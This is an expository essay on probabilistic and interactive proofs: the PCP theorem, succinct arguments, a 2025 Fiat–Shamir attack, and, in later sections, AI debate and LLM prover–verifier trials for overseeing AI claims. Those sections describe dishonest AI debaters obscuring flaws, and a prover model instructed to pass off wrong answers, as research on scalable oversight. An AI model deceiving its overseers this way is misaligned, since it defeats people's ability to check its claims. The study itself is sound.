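Gary Miller and Michael Rabin found a quick way to test whether a large number n is prime. Call a smaller number a *witness* if a short calculation with it shows that n is not prime. A prime has no witnesses, but if n is not prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. So we draw fifty smaller numbers at random and do the calculation for each. If n is not prime, the chance that none of them is a witness is at most 1/4⁵⁰, less than one in 10³⁰.

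Mathematicians use such numbers in practice but do not accept the test as a proof that n is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argues that none of the usual reasons for this attitude is satisfactory. Mathematicians do accept *trial division*, which means dividing n by every number up to its square root. For a 40-digit number this can take 10²⁰ divisions, and a slip in one of them is far more likely than fifty unlucky draws. People can check a deductive proof for mistakes, but they took eleven years to find the one in Kempe's proof, whereas anyone who doubts a random test can simply draw more numbers. Nor can the reason be that deductive proofs give understanding, since trial division doesn't explain why n is prime.

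A number that isn't prime would almost certainly have failed the random test, so the result depends on the truth. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, points out that this distinguishes the test from a lottery, in which a ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket will win or lose. The difference is important because one might object that the test, like the lottery odds, gives only a high probability. Before the draw, most people would not say they know their ticket will lose, even if the odds against it are a million to one.

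Easwaran nevertheless thinks mathematicians have a reason to treat the random test differently. He calls a proof *transferable* if an expert can be convinced by considering its steps alone, without relying on the author's word. Long proofs and proofs that skip routine steps can be transferable, but the random test is not, even if the author publishes all fifty numbers and the calculations. When n is not prime, up to a quarter of the numbers below n may not be witnesses, so a dishonest author can often collect fifty of these and claim to have drawn them at random. Making everyone use a fixed list of numbers, such as the digits of pi, would not always help, because an author with some choice of n could look for a non-prime n that happens to pass.

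Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need to believe anything about the author's numbers because they can draw their own. The author passes on the claim and a method of checking it, much as an incomplete proof leaves the reader to fill in the gaps. Easwaran had anticipated this reply. He compares drawing new numbers to repeating an experiment, which gives the reader a new piece of evidence, not the author's proof. Fallis also responded, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that the benefits of transferability do not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

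For prime numbers, Jackson seems right about what matters in practice, because the reader can repeat the test in seconds and need not take anyone's word for the result. Interactive proofs are a harder case, because repeating one requires the prover as well as coins to flip. If the prover is no longer available, or charges a fee, the reader has only a *transcript*, the record of what each side sent.

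A sumcheck transcript is not evidence for the claimed total if the prover could have known the challenges in advance. Suppose the true total is 10, but the prover wants to claim 11 and knows that the first challenge will be 5. It sends 60X + 26. The values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 86, which add up to 112, or 11 modulo 101. At 5 the value is 326, or 23 modulo 101, which is the true value of g(5, 0) + g(5, 1). The prover can be honest from then on. It sends 13X + 5 and gets the challenge 7, and the final check gives 96 on both sides, so every check succeeds even though the claim is false.

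So a transcript should convince only a reader who trusts that the challenges were random and that the prover did not know them when it sent its messages. For the graph test, the reader must also trust that the verifier kept its coin flips secret. Zero-knowledge proofs make the problem unavoidable, because anyone could have written the verifier's record of the conversation without a prover. Blum's title refers to the fact that a person convinced this way can't then prove the theorem to others.

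Readers don't always have to rely on the verifier's word. Babai suggests calling a proof *publishable* if the prover sends a single message and all the coin tosses come afterwards, since any reader can then toss their own coins years later. The multiplication test is publishable because the prover sends only the product and each reader can draw a fresh prime. Sumcheck doesn't qualify, since the prover's second message depends on the first challenge.

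Another common method is to calculate each challenge from the prover's own messages with a *hash function*, which scrambles its input so that the prover can't tell what challenge a message will produce without trying it. Readers can then recalculate the challenges themselves. But the prover can try false messages in private until one produces a convenient challenge, much as Easwaran's author could look for a suitable n. With only 101 possible challenges, this would take about a hundred attempts, so the field has to be large enough to make the search impractical.

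Several people who don't trust one another can also choose a challenge together. After the prover sends its message, each of them seals a number from 0 to 100 in an envelope. They open the envelopes at the same time and add the numbers modulo 101 to get the challenge. The challenge is random if even one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, so anyone who did this can be sure it is random without trusting the others. They can then vouch for the result together, but someone who was not there still has to believe that at least one of them was honest.

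## How can reading a few symbols of a proof be enough?

Suppose somebody offers us a proof of 17 million lines, one of which is invalid, and we check 1,000 lines chosen at random. We find the bad line with probability 1,000/17,000,000, or about 0.006 percent. To have an even chance of finding it, we would need to read half the proof.

A dishonest author needs only one bad line, such as 0 = 1, because everything else can follow from it by valid steps. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes the same difficulty with logical formulas. A standard method turns a claim into a long list of small conditions that someone can meet all at once only if the claim is true. But even when the claim is false, it is always easy to meet every condition except one.

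In the early 1990s, computer scientists discovered that mistakes are hard to find because of how people write proofs, and that writing proofs differently avoids the problem. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, address journal editors, who often suspect that a long submission is wrong but struggle to find a specific mistake. Authors could submit proofs in a format in which any attempt to prove a false claim has errors almost everywhere.

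### The PCP theorem

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a string of symbols that a verifier checks by tossing coins to choose a few positions and reading only the symbols there. Two papers of 1992 established the PCP theorem. Carsten Lund, one of the inventors of sumcheck, was among the authors. According to the theorem, if a verifier can check proofs of some kind in polynomial time, it is possible to rewrite them so that a fixed number of symbols is enough:

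- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, the verifier always accepts the correctly rewritten proof.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever string the prover supplies.

"False" here means that the claim has no proof of the permitted length. The verifier reads the same number of symbols however long the claim or the proof is, and the rewritten proof is at most polynomially longer than the original. Forty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 1/2⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. Radhakrishnan and Sudan report an estimate that the 1992 verifier has to read about a million bits each time. At that rate, forty repetitions would require reading five megabytes.

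The rewritten proof need not look anything like the original. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an example from the computer scientist Joe Kilian. It concerns the claim that the Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof of at most 10,000 pages. A computer can quickly produce three enormous whole numbers N, L and U such that the claim is true exactly when N has a divisor between L and U. Anyone who has such a proof can convert it into such a divisor, which a reader can check by long division. This format doesn't yet allow spot checks, because a single wrong digit ruins the divisor.

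### Spreading an error

One way to make errors visible everywhere is to replace the proof with a table of sums. All the arithmetic is modulo 2, so every value is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. When a kernel checks a formal proof, it performs many simple operations on bits. We can describe these operations by equations, with a variable for each bit of the proof and each intermediate result. No term in these equations has to be a product of more than two variables. The equations have a solution exactly when there is a proof that the kernel accepts.

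A real proof would give millions of equations, but two are enough to show the method:

xy = 1 and x + y = 1.

The equations have no solution, because the first requires x and y both to be 1, and then x + y is 0. A prover who claims to have a solution must supply a table with the value of every sum that can be made from x, y and xy. An honest table is *linear*, meaning that the entry for a sum always equals the sum of the entries for its parts. If two linear tables differ at all, they differ in exactly half their entries, so a prover can't confine a lie to a few entries.

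Here are three tables that a dishonest prover might try:

| Sum | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| xy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + xy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y + xy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y + xy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier has three tests, and each table passes two of them.

**Equations.** The verifier tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, adds up the included equations, and looks up the result in the table. Table A is an honest table for x = y = 1, which satisfies xy = 1 but not x + y = 1. If the verifier includes both equations, it gets x + y + xy = 0, but the table gives 1. Table A fails for two of the four possible combinations. An honest table would also fail half the time if only one of 17 million equations were wrong, because the coin for that equation decides whether the total comes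 out right, however the other coins land. The verifier therefore has an even chance of noticing the error by reading one entry, wherever the error is.

**Products.** Table B passes the equation test by giving x as 1, y as 0 and their product as 1. To catch the error, the verifier picks two sums of x and y at random, multiplies their entries, and compares the result with the entry for the product. If it picks x and y, it gets 1 × 0 = 0, but the entry for xy is 1. Six of the 16 pairs reveal the error. With more variables, if a linear table gets any product wrong, at least the same share of pairs reveals it.

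**Linearity.** Table C satisfies both equations and gets every product right, but its entries for x, y and x + y are all 1, which is inconsistent because 1 + 1 = 0. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for such inconsistencies that reads three entries. The verifier picks two sums at random, reads their entries and the entry for their total, and checks that the first two add up to the third. Table C fails for 24 of the 64 possible choices.

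In a huge table, a prover could change a few entries and almost always pass the linearity test. But the probability of failing is at least the fraction of entries one would have to change to make the table linear, so a table that usually passes must be nearly linear. To work around the remaining bad entries when finding the value of xy, the verifier picks a random sum r, reads the entries for r and for xy + r, and adds them. Each of these two positions is equally likely to be anywhere in the table, so the verifier will probably avoid the bad entries, even if the prover put one at xy itself. With this precaution, the three tests read eleven entries in total, regardless of the number of variables, and a fixed number of repetitions makes the chance of rejecting a false claim greater than 1/2.

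The drawback is that the table is far too large to write down. A hundred variables and their 4,950 pairwise products give it 2⁵⁰⁵⁰ entries. The PCP theorem guarantees a rewritten proof of manageable length, which takes further ideas to construct.

### From enormous tables to three bits

The original proof of the theorem instead encodes most of the information in polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, which is also why sumcheck works. An error therefore still spreads widely through the table of values, but the table is much shorter. In early versions, the verifier read a number of bits that grew roughly as the square of the logarithm of the proof's length, or about 900 bits for a proof of a billion bits.

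To get from there to a fixed number, the authors used proofs about proofs. Once the verifier has chosen its positions, it only needs to check the small claim that the symbols there would satisfy it. The verifier can avoid reading all of those symbols if the prover has also supplied a checkable proof of that claim for every choice of positions the verifier might make. Repeating this makes the remaining claim so small that even the table of sums is practical. *Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Fournier, 2025) lists both sumcheck and these tables among the ingredients.

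*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2005) gives a much simpler proof of the PCP theorem. In the three-coloring test with locked boxes, a cheating prover may have only one bad edge, and in a graph with a million edges the verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Dinur showed how to transform such a problem so that the smallest possible fraction of violated constraints doubles, while the problem grows only by a constant factor. Ten rounds of this transformation raise the fraction from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the doubling continues until the fraction reaches a fixed constant.

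Each round has two main steps. First, we replace the edges with short walks through the graph. For each vertex, the proof now lists the claimed colors of all the vertices near it, and each new constraint checks every edge on its walk and whether the lists agree. If the graph is well connected, a walk of ten edges is roughly ten times as likely to contain a bad edge as a single edge is to be bad. But the lists are much longer than a single color, so the second step replaces each one with an encoded version that the verifier can test by reading a few short symbols. The table of sums works here because each constraint has a fixed size however large the graph is.

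Johan Håstad had meanwhile reduced the number of bits the verifier reads to three, while keeping the probability that it accepts a false claim to at most slightly above 1/2. Three bits are always enough if the verifier is allowed to miss most false claims.

### Short certificates

The verifier needs access to the rewritten proof, which is longer than the original. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, explains why the two obvious ways of providing it fail. If the prover sends all of it, receiving it takes longer than reading the original proof. If the prover keeps it and answers questions about it, a dishonest prover can succeed every time by making up answers to suit the questions. For example, it can reply 1, 1 and 0 when asked for the entries for x, y and x + y, then give a different value for x + y in the next test.

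Kilian solved this in 1992 by having the prover commit to the whole proof before it receives any questions. The commitment uses a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. For one of the eight-entry tables above, the prover hashes the entries in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, and then the last two results together. It sends only the final output, called the *root*. To reveal an entry later, it sends that entry, the neighboring entry, and the two hashes the verifier needs to recompute the root. If the prover had changed the entry after committing, the recomputed root would not match the original. For a table of a billion entries, the prover sends about thirty hashes with each revealed entry, or roughly a kilobyte.

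*Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first *succinct argument*. In an argument, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. The hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so different tables with the same root exist, and a prover with unlimited computing power, like Merlin, could find them. A real prover can't cheat this way, because we could run it repeatedly from the moment after it sends the root, with new questions each time. If it often convinced the verifier of a false claim, we could collect its answers until we had nearly the whole table. If the answers were consistent, we would have a convincing table for a false claim, which the PCP theorem rules out. Otherwise, the prover would have given two answers for the same entry, and we would have found two inputs with the same hash.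 Chiesa and colleagues make this reasoning precise, although how much security it guarantees against a prover with a given running time is still partly an open question.

Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover hashes the root again and uses the result, in place of the verifier's coin tosses, to work out which entries the verifier would ask for. It puts those entries in a single file with the root and the hashes needed to check them. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced this way of choosing the verifier's questions in 1986. Anyone can recompute the questions, so a third party can check the file years later.

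Because the prover can try out false tables in private, the verifier needs more repetitions. Forty are enough when the verifier tosses the coins and the prover gets one chance, but a computer can make a trillion attempts. With 128 repetitions, a cheating prover would need about 10³⁸ attempts.

False certificates still exist, so the existence of a certificate does not prove the statement true. Micali imagines someone walking on a beach, thinking about a favorite statement, and finding a certificate for it in a pattern in the sand. Even then the walker should be convinced, because wind and waves have not had nearly enough time to produce a false one. A certificate convinces us because we believe that whatever produced it had limited computing power. By contrast, if the steps of a formal proof are valid, the theorem follows from the axioms no matter how much computing went into finding the proof.

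### The attack of 2025

When the verifier picks its questions at random, Kilian's method needs only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Using the hash function to generate the questions requires a stronger assumption. The usual security proofs treat it as a *random oracle*, which returns a truly random answer to each new input. But a real hash function is a short public program, and Arnon and Yogev (2025) write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that security is "merely assumed to carry over".

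Researchers had known since the early 2000s that the assumption can fail, but the only known examples were protocols designed to fail. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to get false statements accepted by a commercially available system based on the protocol for "muggles". Their attack works whichever hash function the system uses.

The system certifies that a given program, run on an input known only to the prover, produced a given output. It first hashes the program, and later hashes determine which parts of the calculation the verifier will examine. This is supposed to make those parts unpredictable while the program is running. But the hash function is itself a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. The three researchers wrote one that takes its own hash as the secret input, computes which parts the verifier will examine, and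 arranges its calculation so that those parts pass the check. A prover who knows the challenges in advance can make sumcheck accept a false total, and this program computes them in advance.

They could also hide this program inside a useful one. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) gives the example of software for grading homework. The altered version gives every student the same grade as the original, but a student with wrong answers can use it to obtain a certificate that it graded those answers "correct". Someone who tested the software on any number of assignments would find nothing wrong.

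Polyhedra, which sells the system, quickly released a patch based on the researchers' suggestion. Arnon and Yogev proposed another repair a month later. Both require the program being certified to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't contain a copy of it, but this limit is too strict for some applications. Rothblum pointed out that stopping this attack does not rule out others. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since reported similar limitations for calculations written as R1CS, a common format for this kind of certificate.

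Experts disagree about the danger. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* predicts no practical break, since the circumstances are still highly contrived. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University is more worried in the near term about ordinary programming errors. Ran Canetti of Boston University thinks the attack is probably serious, because people often modify complex code and an attacker could slip in the malicious part. For someone who checks certificates, the risk depends largely on who chose the program. The prover can't build the trick into a simple program that the verifier chose before the prover was involved, but if the prover supplied the program, passing tests doesn't protect the verifier.

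The earlier security proofs are still valid after the attack, but they assume a random oracle, and no real hash function is one. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls such ideal models "bogus" because they can create confidence in systems that are completely insecure. That is too harsh as a general verdict, since decades of use have turned up few failures, and Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, show that no attack can defeat every version of Micali's construction. But the assumption that a real hash function can stand in for a random oracle is a judgment based on experience, and anyone who vouches for a result because of such a certificate should say so. This can be hard, because descriptions of hash-based systems are inconsistent about how much of their soundness is proved and how much is conjectured, as Skatharoudis (2026)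 finds in *SoK*.

### What the verifier still needs

Micali's certificates cover claims of the form "program M, given input x, produces output y in t steps." For the Riemann hypothesis, M could be a program that reads a file and outputs "yes" if a kernel accepts it as a proof of Mathlib's statement. With the related certificates that allow a secret input, the verifier could check in moments that the prover has a file the kernel accepts, and would not need the 62-gigabyte file itself.

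The verifier reads only a few symbols of the proof, but it has to check them against the whole claim. Micali notes that one early PCP verifier ran too briefly to read the claim, so it could not check that the proof was of the right theorem. Its inventors had to assume that the claim came in an error-correcting format. Anyone relying on a certificate for the Riemann hypothesis would likewise need to know that M contains the right kernel and the right version of Mathlib. Somebody would still have to confirm that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct.

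A certificate of a program's output also does not rule out flaws in the program. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A prover could have correctly certified that the kernel accepted it, and the conjecture would still have been open. Likewise, a certificate that a particular AI model produced a particular answer would not show that the answer was right.

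The PCP theorem also can't help with a proof that exists only in prose. The rewriting starts from a proof in which a machine can check every step, and nobody had one for the Kepler conjecture until 2014. Hales's referees needed someone to fill in the gaps, which took years, and by the time that was finished, proof assistants could check the result directly. Certificates are more likely to be useful for formal proofs that are too large for most people's computers. One group with a large machine could run the kernel, and everyone else could check a short file instead of repeating the run. Producing that file would take a lot of computing time, since *State of the Art Report* (2023) lists the prover's running time among the main overheads of these systems. A certificate would hardly have been worth producing for the Riemann hypothesis, because con-leche checked the entire proof in just over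 three minutes.

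## Can interactive proofs reach questions settled by human judgment?

The protocols described so far check computations that somebody has written out exactly. Suppose an AI drafts a contract and claims it is fair to both sides. No program defines fairness, so at some point a person has to say whether a clause is fair. Computer scientists model that person as an oracle, which others can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. The AI's claim then becomes a claim about the result of a procedure, such as one that asks the oracle about each clause and calls the contract fair if every answer is yes.

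A result about interactive proofs *relativizes* if it still holds when the computation under test can consult an arbitrary oracle. As Chen and colleagues explain, the last step of sumcheck prevents IP = PSPACE from relativizing.

### Why sumcheck fails

Sumcheck ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point, such as (5, 7). Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and 0 if it doesn't, and define y the same way for the second. A person finds the contract unfair only if it includes both. If 1 means fair and 0 means unfair, the polynomial 1 − xy matches all four judgments, and at (5, 7) it equals 67 modulo 101. But the verifier can't ask anyone to judge a contract with five of one clause and seven of the other. It could calculate the value from the four ordinary judgments, but it would need all of them, since changing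 any one changes the result. With 100 optional clauses, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ judgments. The prover could state the value, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

The difficulty disappears if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree and can answer at such points. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for this case in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in the computation and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. If any answer is false, the comparison fails at almost every point. This works for a database because its entries can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's judgments.

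### A limit on every protocol

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules out a protocol that avoids polynomials and works with any oracle. It proves that in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random, no protocol lets a verifier check every computation of t steps with a number of oracle questions that grows more slowly than t, so the verifier may as well run the computation itself. This holds even if the parties exchange many messages and soundness covers only provers with limited resources.

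This is because a single answer may decide the outcome. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is fair only if every clause is fair. If the prover lies about one clause and the verifier asks a person about 100 chosen at random, the verifier will miss the lie nine times out of ten. The verifier can't rely on the prover's statements, because the prover may be lying, and with a random oracle it can't infer the missing answer from the other 999.

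Human judgments are not random. Someone who has seen a person judge 999 clauses can often guess the next verdict. So the theorem does not rule out a protocol that exploits regularities in how people judge, but nobody has described these regularities precisely enough to build one. Instead, researchers have added a second prover or limited the computations they try to check.

### Adding an opponent

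*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate by taking turns making short statements, after which a person judges which system gave the most true and useful information. If one of the 1,000 clauses is unfair, the opponent names it and the person judges only that clause, and if they are all fair, any accusation fails.

Debate also works for more complicated claims. Suppose the first debater claims that for every dispute that might arise, the contract provides a remedy people would consider fair. The opponent picks a dispute, the first debater names the remedy, and the person judges that one case. If the claim is true, the first debater has a good reply to any dispute, and if it is false, the opponent can pick a dispute with no fair remedy. Shamir had to turn claims of this form into polynomials, but debaters can play them out as a game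 in which the person only has to answer an ordinary question. Debate therefore covers all of PSPACE, whatever the oracle.

The judge may have to look at very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least on the order of log n queries, even with random choices. For a million bits, log n is about 20.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

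All this assumes that the debaters play well and actually oppose each other. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They note that Irving and colleagues already acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the original theory, both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater has limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Beth Barnes with describing this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

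In their example, x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and quickly learn that x is not prime. The dishonest debater claims it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false, but to show which range contains one, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If it guesses a range, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more. When only one claim in ten is false at each level, the honest debater's chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million.

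One remedy is to make the debater write out its whole argument beforehand, down to steps a person could judge. In the example, the dishonest debater would have to write out every division, which is impossible. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2023 for debaters with limited computing power, works roughly this way. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the judge needs only a constant number of human judgments, however many the full computation would take. The honest debater's work is also limited, even if its opponent does far more.

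The drawback is that somebody has to write the full argument. In the software example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was attractive partly because it avoided this work.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep short debates without letting obfuscation succeed. In their protocol, one AI is the prover, and the other, the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities:

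1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They then break down that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the last level, a person's judgment settles whether the estimator was right.

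The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low. In the prime number example, the estimator can say that x is not prime and that each range has a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where the estimator was off by only a tenth. If it does the same at the next level, the estimator will be off by about a hundredth. So the prover earns very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

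A dishonest estimator can do the same to a sound argument. Suppose the argument needs all ten of its steps, and the estimator says that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The probability it gives each step is off by only a tenth, but together its estimates imply that the conclusion is false.

To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The ten-step argument has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. With d levels, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. For six levels, that is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if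 ρ is 10.

Mathematical proofs are very unstable in this sense, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use estimates for the rest.

If a true argument is unstable, the prover may lose, but a dishonest prover still can't win on average. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so it gives no error bound for any one contract, whereas sumcheck bounds the error for each claim. It also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and in practice training would have to find the estimator. The bound on the estimator's size grows by a factor of eight with each additional subclaim.

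The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now coauthors. The acknowledgments thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### One prover and a random sample

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues returned to a single prover and limited the computations instead. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, suppose people would judge 52 percent of 10,000 product reviews to be favorable. The conclusion that most are favorable still holds even if nearly 200 answers are wrong, so ε is just under 2 percent.

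Their simplest protocol for robust computations combines spot checks with the hash commitments that Kilian used for long proofs:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, writes down every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list by sending a short hash.
2. It gives a succinct argument that the computation, with those answers, produces the claimed output. Nobody needs the oracle for this, because the answers are now ordinary data.
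3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 percent. If fewer are false, they can't change the output. As in Kilian's method, the commitment keeps the prover from tailoring its answers to the verifier's questions. In the example, about 100 human judgments are enough for this bound, and 500 would reduce the chance of missing the fraud to about one in 24,000. These numbers don't depend on the total number of reviews. Polling random reviews could also estimate the majority without a prover, but the narrow margin would require a sample of a thousand or more.

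This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have another protocol that is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more oracle questions, especially if many questions depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that human judgments are used robustly, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every one of their answers wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can choose where to lie. Suppose we ask three people about each of the contract's 1,000 clauses. The prover can hide an unfair clause by falsifying two of the 3,000 answers, so ε must be below 1/1,500. The verifier then has to make over 3,000 spot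 checks, which saves no work. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

A single early answer can also keep a computation from being robust. If a person first decides whether the contract is a loan or a sale, and all later questions depend on the answer, a false one can change everything after it. The verifier also needs an exact description of how the judgments combine into a verdict. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody has such a description as an open problem.

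### When the verifier can make mistakes

In all these protocols, human judgments define what is correct. But a real person who checks an AI's claim may get tired or misread something. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (LLM stands for large language model), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) treat the person as the verifier and allow for such mistakes. In 2025, Baotong Zhang and João Sedoc had made the stronger assumption of an *effective verifier*, who can confirm valid responses and identify errors before getting tired.

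In the new version, the person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The number required depends on how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how reliably the person carries it out. The main example is an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer repeatedly picks one requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares the times.

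Suppose there are 20 requirements and the organizer does each check correctly 99 percent of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, the rule requires 60 randomly chosen checks to pass. But each check can also reject a good schedule by mistake, so a good one is guaranteed only a 55 percent chance of passing. Checking all 20 requirements once is better, because it accepts a bad schedule at most 1 percent of the time and a good one at least 82 percent of the time. As with the 1,000-clause contract, random sampling is a poor way to find a single fault.

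The method works better when a fault affects many possible checks. To test a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. If each check is again 99 percent reliable, five passed checks are enough, and a correct product passes all five at least 95 percent of the time. Few questions of human judgment have a test like this.

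Zhang and colleagues assume these error rates rather than measure them. In their simulations, one language model questioned another, and no people took part. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover had been instructed to pass off as correct.

### Trials with language models

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had tested a similar dialogue in May on models from early 2026. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and gave three to five subclaims in support. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers counted an answer as high-confidence if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

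The table compares high-confidence answers with the rest on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Test | Prover and verifier | High-confidence share | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
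| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On GPQA Diamond, a weaker verifier could often pick out a stronger model's reliable answers. Sedoc and colleagues think the verifier could spot a step that didn't follow even without knowing the subject. Flash-Lite was much less useful, since most of the answers it rejected were right. On the harder test, the answers Haiku approved were less likely to be right than those it rejected. They attribute this to Haiku challenging claims it partly understood and accepting those it couldn't evaluate at all.

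They describe such a collapse as a warning that requires no answer key. But they could see it only because they knew the correct answers, and someone using the method on a new question wouldn't know them.

A simpler method did as well or better with the same prover. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 percent of questions, and the shared answer was right in 91.5 percent of those cases. A stricter version of the dialogue accepted 65 percent of answers, of which 89.9 percent were right, though it used about six model calls instead of eight. The two methods caught different mistakes. The eight answers agreed on a wrong choice 12 times, and the stricter dialogue withheld approval in eight of those cases.

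The dialogue also assumes that the prover is honestly defending its best answer, so it lacks the soundness of an interactive proof. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than when two sides debated. Many of the human judges' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. These results support including an opponent, at least when the prover may be trying to mislead.

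The verifier's competence is no longer a problem when a program can do the checking. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. For example, a model could output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so none can be larger than 6.

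Soundness here holds for every possible prover and every question, so it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer, which researchers measure as an average over many questions. But as Chen and colleagues note, the method is for computations that already have interactive proofs.

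## How does an AI decision differ from a theorem?

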